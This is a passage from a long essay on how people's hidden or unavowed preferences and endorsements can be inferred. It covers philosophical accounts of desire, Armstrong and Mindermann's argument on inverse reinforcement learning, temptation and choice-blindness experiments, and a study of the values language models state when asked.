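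Another test is whether the behaviour stops once the goal is met. This helps with acts that, as Bernard Williams noted, may have only a symbolic relation to an unconscious desire. The man in the earlier example wants a new inkstand, and this wish makes him clumsy enough to smash the old one. If the old one were iron, he might lose it instead, and the accidents should end once he had a new one. But if breaking inkstands only expresses his resentment of office work, he will probably soon break the new one too.

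Neither test is conclusive. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that a certain serving motion will make him double fault, and is so nervous that he serves that way. If he came to fear a different motion, he would probably slip into that one. His behaviour changes with his beliefs about what causes a double fault, though he has no desire to double fault. The other test handles this case better, since a double fault only makes him more nervous, but it is hard to apply to goals that are never finished, such as being a good father. Someone who visits her aunt purely from duty may also pass both tests, and philosophers disagree about whether she must desire to go. A single failure to respond also proves little, because desires affect people less when they are tired or in low spirits.

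Suppose one spring Ines's cousin forgets to send the contract. If she has been signing out of habit, she may let it lapse, but if she wants to stay, she will probably ask for it. She might also ask because she dreads a quarrel, so suppose her parents convince her they would be happy to see her go. Finally, suppose the firm finds an excellent successor who knows every old customer by name. If Ines now leaves gladly, she wanted someone to look after the customers and signed to ensure it. If she finds fault with this successor and the next two, she probably wants to stay for its own sake.

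### Three explanations of one signature

These tests assume that Ines is fairly competent, so that if she wants something and sees a new way to get it, she will tend to take it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much inferences about preferences depend on assumptions like this. They were writing about *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a computer program infers what people want from what they do, but the argument applies to human observers too.

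Armstrong and Mindermann explain someone's behaviour in two parts. A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A *planner*, p, turns the reward function into a *policy*, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function explain the policy if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer could not help.

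They first show that any reward function at all is compatible with any policy. Whatever R is, there is a planner that ignores it and produces π. For a simple case, take Ines's choice between signing and leaving. She signs, and all of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of signing | Value of leaving | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational planner with R | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value |
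| Anti-rational planner with −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower value |
| Indifferent planner with no reward | 0 | 0 | Signs, whatever the values are |

The rational explanation is that she wants to stay. The anti-rational explanation is that she wants to leave and reliably does what she wants least. A third explanation is that she is indifferent and signs anyway. An observer can extend these explanations to her entire life by letting the reward function R assign 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Her statement that she wants to leave doesn't settle which explanation is right, because her policy includes what she says, and the planner can produce that statement like any other action.

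This is worse than the ambiguity that researchers already knew about. Doubling every reward makes no difference to what someone prefers, and an observer can resolve other uncertainties by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. When the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is, more environments need not help. Mistakes could also be costly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure them by *regret*, the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy actually followed:

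Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R)

An adaptation of an earlier theorem shows that, whatever a helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible. A helper that cannot rule out any reward function therefore cannot rule out regret that high.

### Why simplicity does not help

Most people would dismiss the anti-rational explanation as perverse and look for the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, which is known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. Their argument goes as follows:

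1. Take the simplest planner and reward function that fit the policy. A program can recover the policy from them by applying one to the other, which requires very little extra code.
2. Given the policy, a few more lines produce any of the three explanations in the table. For the rational one, the program needs only to give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and then pick the highest number.
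3. All three explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest one there is.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a true explanation of behaviour from its opposite. The negative of a planner p is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so the negative planner given the negative reward produces the original behaviour. Adding two minus signs to a program barely lengthens it. If Ines wants to stay and chooses sensibly, an explanation in which she wants to leave and chooses against her own wants is about equally simple.

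Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the three in the table, because it would have to specify a person's biases exactly. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person may judge her own values differently if the questions come in another order. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The rest depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design one in which the right explanation is a single character.

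Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the explanations in the table, but not an explanation that uses one of them for some situations and another for the rest.

When a man runs for a train and misses it, almost everyone agrees that he wanted to catch it. From such agreement, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. The assumptions let us dismiss the possibility that Ines is an anti-rational planner. Unavowed preferences are especially difficult because two of the usual assumptions conflict. Ines wants to stay if we assume she is good at getting what she wants, but to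 leave if we assume she is good at knowing what she wants.

### What a fixed model or a look inside can add

An observer can infer more about what someone wants by assuming a specific model of how people choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how much ambiguity about the reward remains under each of the field's most common models. It also gives exact conditions for how far someone's behaviour can depart from a model before the model leads to wrong conclusions about what she wants.

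One common model treats people as noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to choose an action the more they value it, and that their mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this model gives the wrong result when people repeat the same kind of mistake. A man who fails every morning to stop smoking looks like someone who wants to smoke. If Ines gives in to her family every spring, the model similarly implies that she wants to stay. A precise account of what the model leaves open will not correct this, because the model wrongly assumes that mistakes are random.

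Another reply is that evidence from inside the agent can decide between explanations that fit the same behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls, which fits two exactly opposite reward functions. She may want money, in which case she must think she will probably win, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by losing, in which case she must think she will probably lose. Evidence of what she expects could therefore decide between them.

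But the steps that lead to the call are different. If Alice wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. If she wants Bob, she estimates that chance from his manner and calls if it is below half. Someone who could see which calculation she was doing would know which she wanted.

This works only if the quantity in her head represents her chance of winning, and brains lack the labels that might suggest this in a program. An observer could also watch Alice play when she already knows Bob's cards, though interpreting her play would again require normative assumptions. Still, the example supports the holistic view of desire, which counts attention and thought as well as action. If Ines thinks about her customers every time she picks up the pen, those thoughts are better evidence of why she signs than the signature is.

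### Why restraint is ambiguous

Meta-preferences are harder to detect than first-order preferences because a conflict between two first-order desires can look just like a meta-preference, as with Heathwood's smoker. A man who gazes at the cake trolley and orders only coffee may want his craving for sweets not to control what he does, or he may want to lose weight more than he wants cake. He behaves the same way in both cases, and the effort of resisting may feel the same.

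One could ask what he would want if the cake were harmless. If he would be glad of his appetite, he probably objected to the weight. If he would still want to be rid of the appetite, he probably does have a meta-preference. Few people ever face such a choice, and their guesses about what they would want may be poor.

*Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes that an AI system should start from the preferences people reveal in their behaviour and then correct for bias, counting something as a bias only if the person regards it as one at some level. Two of its examples show why behaviour alone cannot reveal which choices are biased. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser supposedly ordered apple pie instead of blueberry, then switched to blueberry on hearing that there was also cherry. Most people would not want to choose this way. But a polite guest may take the second-largest slice of cake, and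 would take a different slice if the largest one were gone. Her choice also depends on an option she doesn't take, but she sees nothing wrong with choosing that way. An AI system could ask people which of their habits they endorse, but its choice of questions could influence their answers.

### Choices between menus

People can also reveal preferences by what they do before a temptation arrives. In 2001, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a model in which someone first chooses a menu and later chooses an item from it. Suppose she prefers an apple to a brownie. If she cares only about what she eats and expects to choose the apple, the menu {apple, brownie} is as good to her as {apple}. But she may strictly prefer {apple} because resisting the brownie is unpleasant, even if she expects to succeed.

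In the model, u measures how good each item is without temptation, and v measures how tempting it is. The value of a menu A is

V(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the items in A. She later picks the item with the highest u + v, and the cost of self-control is the difference between the temptation of the most tempting item and that of the one she picks.

Suppose u is 10 for the apple and 4 for the brownie, while v is 0 for the apple and 3 for the brownie. The menu {apple} is then worth 10 and {brownie} is worth 4. Offered both, she picks the apple, because 10 is more than 4 + 3, but the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7. If the brownie's temptation rose to 8, she would pick it, and the menu would be worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as having only the brownie. So a person who ranks the mixed menu strictly between the other two seems to expect that the brownie will tempt her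 and that she will resist it.

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked for such people in a laboratory at New York University. Each of the 120 participants wrote down a strange event from her life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The experimenter then read it in front of everyone and looked surprised. For about 45 minutes, participants then watched a number that changed every second and reported it each of the five times they were prompted. They earned $2 for each correct answer, but anyone who read the story was paid for only four prompts.

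Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a choice between the two during the task. Their ranking affected which menu they got, but half the time they got the choice regardless of how they had ranked it, so Toussaert could see what people did when they faced a temptation they had wanted to avoid. She also asked how much money or extra time they would give up to get a menu they had ranked higher, and used their answers to reclassify them.

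| Ranking, from best to worst | Likely interpretation | Initial ranking | After willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story, choice, story | Expects to resist at a cost | 35.8% | 23.3% |
| No story and choice tied, then story | Not tempted | 9.2% | 30.0% |
| Choice, no story, story | Wants to keep the option open | 20.8% | 10.8% |
| No story, story, choice | Would feel guilty about choosing to read | 6.7% | 8.3% |
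| No story, then choice and story tied | Expects to give in | 2.5% | 2.5% |

If people had ranked the menus at random, about 7.7 per cent would have given any particular ranking. Of the 43 who initially gave the first ranking in the table, one guessed that another person with the same ranking would read the story. Twenty-seven of the 43 faced the choice, and one of them read the story, compared with a quarter of the other participants who faced the choice.

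One rival explanation is that they were unsure how strong the temptation would be. *Costly self control* shows that a model with this uncertainty can produce the same choices between menus as Gul and Pesendorfer's model. In the earlier example, someone with an even chance of giving in to the brownie would value the mixed menu at (10 + 4) ÷ 2 = 7, the same as if she expected to resist and lose 3 by doing so.

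Toussaert collected participants' predictions partly to test this explanation, and the predictions count against it. But a small doubt about whether they would resist reading the story would be enough to explain how little they would pay. On average, participants with this ranking would give up only about 14 cents, counting extra minutes as money, to have no access to the story instead of a choice. Reading it could cost them $2, so if they cared only about money, a 7 per cent chance of giving in would justify paying 14 cents. Someone with so small a doubt would still predict that she would not read the story.

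The task scores give some independent evidence that resisting takes effort. About 52 per cent of participants with no access answered every prompt correctly, compared with 32 per cent of those with a choice. The gap was similar but only marginally significant after adjusting for participants' preferences, and Toussaert warns that the experiment was too small to detect modest differences reliably. In a later experiment, *Information and Temptation* (2023), almost half of the participants had menu preferences implying that they were tempted by information they did not want. Few of them went on to make inconsistent choices, and the rest seemed to need meaningful effort to control themselves.

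Even if such costs are real, they don't establish a meta-preference. Gul and Pesendorfer's model contains two rankings of food and no ranking of preferences. Someone may want the brownie out of the house only because resisting it is tiring, as she might want a noisy clock out of her bedroom. *Preference over preferences* also notes that choices between menus depend heavily on what people think of the outcomes, and so reveal only indirectly what they think about the act of choosing.

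Toussaert's participants also knew which menus they preferred. A man with an unavowed preference might instead never have brandy at home, say he just doesn't think to buy it, and sincerely deny worrying about his drinking. If he also leaves a gift bottle at a friend's flat and finds an excuse to miss a whisky tasting, he is acting differently in each situation, but always in a way that keeps him from drink. He probably wants to keep away from it, though we would need more evidence to show that he also wants not to desire it.

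### A mind with a hidden part

In a 2009 essay, *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, the computer engineer Wei Dai described an imaginary agent whose hidden preferences shape its conscious ones. Its unconscious part wants health, sex, status and power. This part cannot act directly, but it controls the conscious part's pleasure and pain and can change what the conscious part values as an end in itself. The conscious part decides what to do and is normally unaware of this influence.

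An agent might become fascinated by number theory because success in mathematics would bring it status. It would sincerely say that it loved mathematics for its own sake. If its prospects changed, it might suddenly feel that mathematics was a waste of time and that it should go into politics to help people. Once it had gained power, its altruism might fade.

The two tests can detect a hidden preference here, but only over a long period. The agent's interests change when a different activity becomes a better means to status, and its altruism fades once it has served its purpose. Someone who observed only the years of mathematics would have little reason to doubt what the agent said. The unconscious part also has something like a meta-preference, since it favours some conscious preferences over others. The conscious part has never endorsed this meta-preference and might be appalled by it.

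The model can also explain too much. Some people lose interest in mathematics because they are bored, and some politicians abandon their ideals because governing is hard. An observer determined to find a desire for status can find one in almost any career. Better evidence would be that someone's interests followed status even when that made her work duller and less useful, and that they didn't change when only her enjoyment did.

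Dai's main question was whether an observer should extract from such an agent the preferences of its two parts taken as one agent, those of the conscious part alone, or some compromise between the two. Even a complete record of what the agent did and what happened in each part would not answer that question.

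## Endorsements that the agent cannot put into words

In Dai's imaginary agent, only the conscious part can speak, so it can explain at length why mathematics is worth doing even though another part steered it towards mathematics. Real people are not divided so neatly, but many of them favour some of their own desires over others and could not say so if asked. Whether they endorse those desires depends partly on whether a person can endorse a desire without being able to put the endorsement into words.

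### A language of worth

Charles Taylor argued in "What Is Human Agency?" that people evaluate their desires in a language of higher and lower worth. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) explains that Taylor started from Frankfurt's second-order desires and then distinguished two ways of evaluating a desire. In *weak* evaluation, a person works out what she feels like, as when she picks vanilla ice cream over strawberry. In *strong* evaluation, she judges the desire itself as noble or base, deep or shallow. Meijer imagines someone eating an ice cream on the beach when a child starts to drown. This person thinks the desire to save the child is worthier than the desire to go on eating, and would rather be someone who wants to save the child.

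Taylor's example is a man who cannot resist rich desserts. He may think that someone who ruins his health for cream cakes is not an admirable person, and long to be free of the habit. Or he may think only about his weight and cholesterol, and conclude that he would get more satisfaction overall from eating less. He might refuse the same cake either way, but in the first case he sees a struggle between dignity and weakness. Taylor thought he could see it like that only because he had words for the contrast. The word "courageous", for example, means little to someone who has no idea of cowardice. A person who only weighs her likings can say only that she prefers one thing to another.

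Taylor also thought that putting an evaluation into words partly changes it, whereas describing a table leaves the table as it was. A person who tries to say what matters to her is trying to be faithful to a sense of importance that is still mostly unspoken, and her words make it more definite. She can still get it wrong, because some descriptions are shallow or self-deceiving. Trying out a phrase also doesn't change what she feels unless she comes to see herself as it describes her.

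Sometimes a new self-description changes an evaluation so much that the evaluation disappears. Taylor described Pete, who makes trouble at home because he feels that, as the eldest, he is owed something. After talking with his parents and with social workers, he realises that his behaviour was unjustified. The belief behind it was confused and largely unconscious, and he could not keep holding it once he saw what it was. Taylor considered this a gain in insight because Pete changed his mind by clearing up a confusion. Whether a new self-description clears up a confusion is a useful test of it, but the test is hard to apply to oneself, because people who talk themselves into something also feel that they now see clearly.

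The philosopher Owen Flanagan objected that Taylor had described one type of person, someone reflective and articulate with high standards, and had mistaken this for what it takes to be a person. Flanagan mentioned Tolstoy's peasants, who live from day to day without putting their values into words. He also thought that someone could be decent without ethical commitments at the centre of her life, and suggested Lucille Ball and Mick Jagger as possible examples.

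Meijer replies that everyone evaluates both weakly and strongly, so people do not divide into two types. Meijer adds that strong evaluation need not be ethical, since a person can also think some music or ways of dressing truly better than others. Laitinen (2008), in *Human agents as strong evaluators*, also defends Taylor against Flanagan's counterexamples, and holds that people evaluate strongly even if they believe a theory on which nobody does. Taylor later wrote that a person can act on a strong evaluation without having put it into words or examined it critically. She only needs a sense that some of her desires and goals are higher than others.

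These replies save Taylor's claim by conceding most of Flanagan's point. In the original essay, Taylor contrasted the strong evaluator with a simple weigher, who cannot say *why* one option is better. If strong evaluators can also be unable to explain their choices, something other than speech has to distinguish them from people who merely like one thing more than another, and their feelings about themselves are a good candidate. Suppose a carpenter sands the undersides of drawers that nobody will ever touch. Asked why, he shrugs and says that's how you do it. But unlike a man who just enjoys sanding, he is ashamed of a drawer he once left rough, thinks less of a colleague who skips the job, and is annoyed with himself when he longs to go home early.

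Words still matter for fine distinctions. The carpenter can be ashamed of shoddy work without a theory of craftsmanship, but nobody can be ashamed of being "provincial" or "inauthentic" without first learning the idea. So Ines could be ashamed of neglecting customers without ever calling herself loyal. If a friend now calls her signing "loyalty", she may feel proud of it, and if the friend calls it "fear of change", she may feel embarrassed and leave. Her explanation afterwards might be true of her from then on and still be a poor guide to why she signed last spring.

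### Avowing an endorsement and learning of one

Ines could also come to believe that she is loyal because her relatives have persuaded her that the evidence is overwhelming. The philosopher Richard Moran distinguished between inferring one's own attitude from evidence and *avowing* it. A person who is asked whether she believes it will rain normally thinks about the weather, not about herself. Moran called this *transparency*, because she answers a question about her own mind by answering one about the world. An avowal is an answer given in this way, and it commits her to a view of its subject, such as the weather.

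Moran's example is a patient in psychoanalysis whose analyst tells her that she feels betrayed. She trusts the analyst and accepts this, so she can truthfully say "I must feel betrayed". But when she thinks about the person who supposedly betrayed her, she does not find that he let her down, so she cannot avow the feeling.

A person can have ample evidence of her own attitudes without avowing them. Moran imagined someone with perfectly reliable and immediate access to her attitudes, as if she could read her own mind. If her judgment about whether she had been betrayed made no difference to what she felt, she still would not be avowing anything, because she would know her feelings much as she might know someone else's.

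The difference also affects how a person can use what she knows. Moran discussed Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who sincerely resolved yesterday never to gamble again and today approaches the gaming table. If he asks how strong his resolution is, he treats it as a fact about himself from which he might predict what he will do. No such fact will keep him from the table unless he resolves again. Similarly, a person who learns from her analyst that she wants her generosity to prevail has a reason to predict that she will be generous, but she has not yet committed herself to generosity in any way she could draw on when she next decides whether to give.

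Moran's contrast is less sharp for desires than for beliefs. A woman who doesn't know whether she wants to move to Lisbon may picture herself arriving there and notice that her heart sinks. She is treating a reaction as evidence, but she still seems to be finding out what she wants in a first-personal way. Someone with a craving may have little to deliberate about. Endorsement looks more like belief, since a person can usually ask whether a desire is worth having.

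It is harder to say whether an endorsement that the agent knows of only from evidence is still an endorsement. Suppose Ruth says she dislikes her own competitiveness. Her analyst points out that she despises colleagues who don't compete, tells stories about her victories and worries when she feels herself mellowing. Ruth concedes that she must approve of being competitive. But when she asks herself whether it is a good way to be, she answers no. On his 1971 view, Frankfurt could have said that she has an unconscious second-order volition. Moran's account suggests instead that Ruth has discovered something in herself that she doesn't endorse.

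One way to choose between these descriptions is to see what would change the hidden approval. If Ruth learns that her rivalry led to a friend losing his job, and her contempt for uncompetitive colleagues then fades without her noticing, her approval was responding to a reason, as opinions do. It then seems fair to call it an endorsement that she can't yet voice. If nothing she learns affects it, it is more like a fixed habit of feeling. In either case she cannot offer it as her reason for competing, because she would have to say that competing is worthwhile, which she doesn't think.

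### Autism and self-reflection

Some people find it difficult to report their own mental states even with help. In *Autism, Metacognition, and the Deep Self* (2017), the philosopher Nathan Stout used this to argue against theories on which a person's deep self depends on reflecting on her own attitudes. *Metacognition* is thinking about one's own mental states. Stout's argument is roughly this:

1. Many theories say that a person has a deep self only if she can reflect on her own mental states and form attitudes towards them.
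2. Research suggests that autism often impairs this ability.
3. Autistic people nevertheless have deep selves, and can act in ways that express who they are.
4. So a deep self does not require the kind of self-reflection that these theories demand.

The third premise is hard to deny. A man who has spent thirty years restoring signal boxes, and is miserable when someone does it carelessly, has deep commitments by any ordinary standard, even if he can say little about his states of mind.

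The second premise needs more care. A 2019 meta-analysis by Kinnaird and colleagues found *alexithymia*, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions, in about half of autistic people and about 5 per cent of others. The other half of autistic people do not have it, and some autistic writers describe their own values with great precision. Someone who has difficulty naming emotions may also still be able to evaluate their desires. A defender of Frankfurt could say that the theory requires only some capacity to reflect, so a reduced capacity is enough.

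This reply saves the theory only by requiring less reflection. If a person can have a full set of deep commitments with very little self-reflection, then reflection is probably not what makes the commitments hers. Arpaly and Schroeder's whole-self view avoids this problem because its test is how much of a person's life depends on a desire. Watson's account does worse here, at least when he identifies values with what a person would articulate in a calm moment.

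### Reasons that people make up

People who easily explain their choices may still be inventing the explanations. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a stall where shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but they explained their choice by qualities such as the knit or the feel, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

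In another of their experiments, people memorised pairs of words and then named a detergent. Those who had memorised "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide, but they said it was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who only read about such situations gave much the same explanations as the people in them. They concluded that both groups relied on common ideas about what usually causes what, and that the participants had not observed the causes of their own choices.

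The stockings experiment may show less than this. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that shoppers probably inspected the stockings from left to right. If so, position could have influenced their choice by making the last pair seem the nicest. A woman who said she liked the knit would then have correctly reported her reason, without knowing why she liked it. She was also explaining a choice, not endorsing a desire. Someone can be wrong about why she took up the violin and still wholeheartedly endorse playing it.

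Research on *choice blindness* bears more directly on endorsement. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants spotted the switch at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials. Including people who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent.

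Many participants justified a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. Overall, the reasons people gave for switched photographs were as specific, emotional and confident as those they gave for real choices, so an interviewer could not have used fluency to tell them apart.

People may not care much about which of two strangers is more attractive, so Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral opinions in 2012. They gave 160 people a survey of twelve statements on a clipboard. Some people rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent is ever permissible, and others rated positions on current controversies, such as government surveillance of email. When a participant turned the page, a patch of glue on the back of the clipboard pulled off part of the sheet and exposed two statements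 with the opposite meaning. Her ratings were unchanged, so she now appeared to hold the opposite of the views she had just given. The experimenter then asked her to explain some of her answers.

Participants failed to notice most of the reversals, and 69 per cent missed at least one of the two. About half argued without hesitation for the opposite of at least one opinion they had marked minutes earlier. The group used a similar trick during the 2010 Swedish election campaign, altering voters' answers so that they seemed to favour the other political bloc. Voters detected at most 22 per cent of the altered answers. Afterwards, 48 per cent of the voters were willing to consider switching between the left-wing and right-wing coalitions.

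The participants in these experiments may never have had settled opinions. Or they may have had opinions, forgotten exactly what they had marked, and trusted the sheet in front of them. The participants' later attitudes help to decide between these explanations. In a 2014 study of faces, participants who had accepted a switched photograph were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues covertly changed people's answers on political issues, and participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they accepted a change, their opinions moved towards the false answer and were still different a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those asked to give arguments for "their" view. A second experiment, with 232 people, replicated these results.

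In a large study in Argentina, Andrés Rieznik and colleagues (2017) also found that people accepted altered political answers, but unlike the Swedish researchers, they found no change in voting intentions. Answers given with strong agreement and high confidence were very hard to switch. Even when participants failed to notice a switch, they were less confident about the altered answers than about the ones they had really given. Part of the original opinion apparently survived, though participants did not mention it and may not have been aware of it.

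So some of the participants probably did have an attitude that their words contradicted, and others made one up on the spot. People in either group could give good reasons confidently, so resistance is better evidence that an attitude already existed. If Ines's cousin tells her that she once promised never to abandon the old customers, she may start defending the promise whether or not she made it. But if the cousin falsely reminds her that she was in favor of leaving, and she tries to defend leaving but can't sound convinced, she has probably cared about the customers for some time.

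### Asking without creating the answer

The 2018 experiment is a problem for anyone who hopes to discover endorsements by asking about them. An interviewer naturally follows an answer with "Why?", and arguing for a view is what made the false ones last. A person who says for the first time that she is glad to be ambitious may be reporting something that was already true, or she may equally be making up her mind as she speaks, and the two will sound alike. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what she endorsed before the conversation, but less to Taylor, who expected people to change as they found words.

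Armstrong's procedure for combining a person's preferences depends on such questions because people have never considered most of the situations it must rank. To limit how much the questioning itself could change a person's views, he proposed *one-step hypotheticals*. An AI system would work out how she would answer one brief question if she were asked it as she is now, rather than predict what she would think after months of discussion. A long series of questions could lead her to almost any view, with each step seeming reasonable. The system also need not actually ask her the question, and a question she never hears can't change her.

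This protects the person better than it ensures that the answer is genuine, since a predicted answer can be as much an invention as a spoken one. Short questions can also be leading. "Would you be ashamed to hand these people over to a stranger?" and "Would you be glad to have a life of your own at last?" each take one step to answer, and Ines might say yes to both. One could word the same question in many ways and trust only the answers that stay the same, but this would leave out some real endorsements. A person who has never thought about her ambition may at first be swayed by every wording and still recognise one of them as right.

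Longer conversations can also help. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but gave some participants expert help in describing how they had made their choice. These participants detected the switch in 80 per cent of cases. The interviewer guided them back to what they had looked at and felt, without suggesting what it had been. So whether talking reveals or obscures an attitude seems to depend a good deal on whether the content comes from the person or the interviewer.

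Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, accept that people often construct preferences in unfamiliar situations, and try to help them do it well. Their system uses a language model to learn what an individual user means by a value such as respect. The user watches several varied examples of a simulated agent's behaviour and comments on each. The language model then suggests features she may be relying on and others she might consider. She says which features matter to her and why, and can go back to the examples if her view has changed.

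Once she says that her view is stable, the system looks for cases it can't predict. If *p* is the probability the model gives to her calling a case respectful and *q* the probability it gives to disrespectful, its uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p − q|.

A case with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.2, while one with 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9. The system prompts the user about the case with the highest uncertainty and adds the user's explanation to its stored information.

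Blair and colleagues tried this with 21 people who judged whether an agent behaved respectfully while it picked apples among other agents' orchards, and with 9 people who decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. To save time, the researchers took each person through each stage only once. The system predicted the participants' judgements 9 to 12 per cent more accurately than a version that collected comments and explanations without the reflective dialogue.

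The gain has two possible explanations. The dialogue may have brought out what the participants already thought about respect. But they labelled the 50 test cases after the dialogue, so it may also have given them a way of thinking that they then applied to the test. A participant who had never considered who owned the apples might have started to care about it when the language model mentioned it. To separate these explanations, the researchers could have asked for some labels beforehand and more a few weeks later. The difference matters a lot for finding out what a user valued all along, but it may not matter much for a system that serves her from now on, provided that she is still happy with her answers later.

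### Words without a settled attitude

A person can also state an endorsement sincerely, with no outside influence, and not have it. Tom says he wants to be moved more by love of his children's company and less by ambition. He considers family life more worthwhile, and he isn't trying to impress anyone. In Moran's terms, he has done what avowal requires, because he has answered the question of what he wants by considering what is worth wanting. But he may only believe that he *ought* to want this.

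Tom's behaviour on working weekends doesn't show whether he endorses his ambition, because Frankfurt's unwilling addict also keeps acting on the desire he rejects. The willing addict, who would try to restore a fading craving, suggests a better test. If Tom's ambition fades during a Saturday at the zoo and he rings a colleague that evening to get it back, his second-order desire is probably the opposite of the one he states. On Watson's account, merely believing that family life is better also doesn't make it one of Tom's values.

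Such beliefs still have effects. Tom may feel guilty, choose a different job or teach his son to live differently, and in time he may come to want what he says he wants. Until then, an observer who took his word would credit him with a meta-preference he lacks.

The same problem is extreme in language models, because they produce fluent statements of value on request. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four of them which of two qualities a future update should improve. The 32 qualities, such as honesty, pride and a clear sense of what one is, came from five questionnaires that psychologists use to study how people see themselves. Yazan tested all 496 possible pairs in both orders. He also varied whether improving one quality would reduce the other, whether the update was for the model or for another AI assistant, and whether the model or its developers should choose. This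 gave eight versions of each question and 31,744 responses.

When the update was for the model itself and had no downside, honesty won 84.3 per cent of its comparisons on average, followed by care for the people the model works with (80.2) and clarity about its own preferences (79.8). Qualities related to self-esteem averaged only 25.5 per cent, and pride came last with 9.7. The rankings changed little with the wording. Of 384 comparisons between versions, 26 showed a statistically reliable shift, mostly when the update was for another assistant. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, chose pride in 17.7 per cent of its comparisons for itself and in 37.1 per cent for another assistant.

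The individual answers were much less steady than the rankings. Among pairs that produced a clear choice, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B reversed their choice in nearly half when the two options swapped places. The shoppers at the stocking stall were also swayed by position. Yazan counted each reversed pair as a tie, which pulls both scores towards 50 per cent, so position can't explain why honesty came near the top and pride at the bottom. But the average over hundreds of questions can be stable even if many of them have no stable answer.

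Even a stable ranking could have several sources. Developers train these models to be helpful, honest and harmless, so a model that ranks honesty first may be repeating a description of the role it was trained for. Yazan suggests that the low scores for pride could reflect a trained rule about how an assistant should present itself, or an assumption that its self-esteem is already sufficient. The models' apparent wish to understand themselves might come from training texts that dwell on how poorly anyone understands such systems. He leaves open whether the answers reflect stable preferences, and notes that language models' descriptions of themselves often don't match their behaviour. He proposes next giving the models tasks in which they have to act on the same trade-offs instead of answering questions about them. Such tasks would help to detect a model in Tom's position, though developers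 can also train how a model acts.

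## How idealised preferences are constructed, and where the construction fails

Ines's signatures conflict with what she says, and questioning her may change what she thinks. Many philosophers would instead look to her idealised preferences, which are those an improved version of her would have, and treat these as the ones that count. Loeb (1995) traces part of the appeal of this approach to the thought that what is good for someone must be able to motivate her. She would want it if she understood it, even if she doesn't want it now.

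Idealising preferences is meant to explain how people can be wrong about their own good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want any, even though they would love it. Idealising also offers an answer to the case of the smoker who resists smoking for a month and then dies of an aneurysm. Heathwood notes that the smoker might not have wanted to resist if he had known he was about to die, though Heathwood himself rejects idealised theories and counts only actual desires.

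Most of these theories claim that the improved person's preference makes something good for her, and is not just evidence that it is good. Much of the trouble comes from this claim.

### Five ways to improve an agent

In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through what he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without anyone praising or rewarding her. A desire is rational if it would survive this process. For example, a man might have dreaded dogs since one bit him at age four. His dread is irrational if it would eventually fade were he to picture, whenever he met a dog, how rarely dogs bite.

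Brandt counted only facts available to the science of the person's day. According to *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of this debate by the writer Gwern, Loeb objected that this implausibly makes a person's good depend on when she lives. Thinking vividly about the facts causes problems too. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an official who stays honest only by not dwelling on how well he could live on bribes. Cognitive psychotherapy might destroy his honesty, but that hardly shows his honesty was a mistake.

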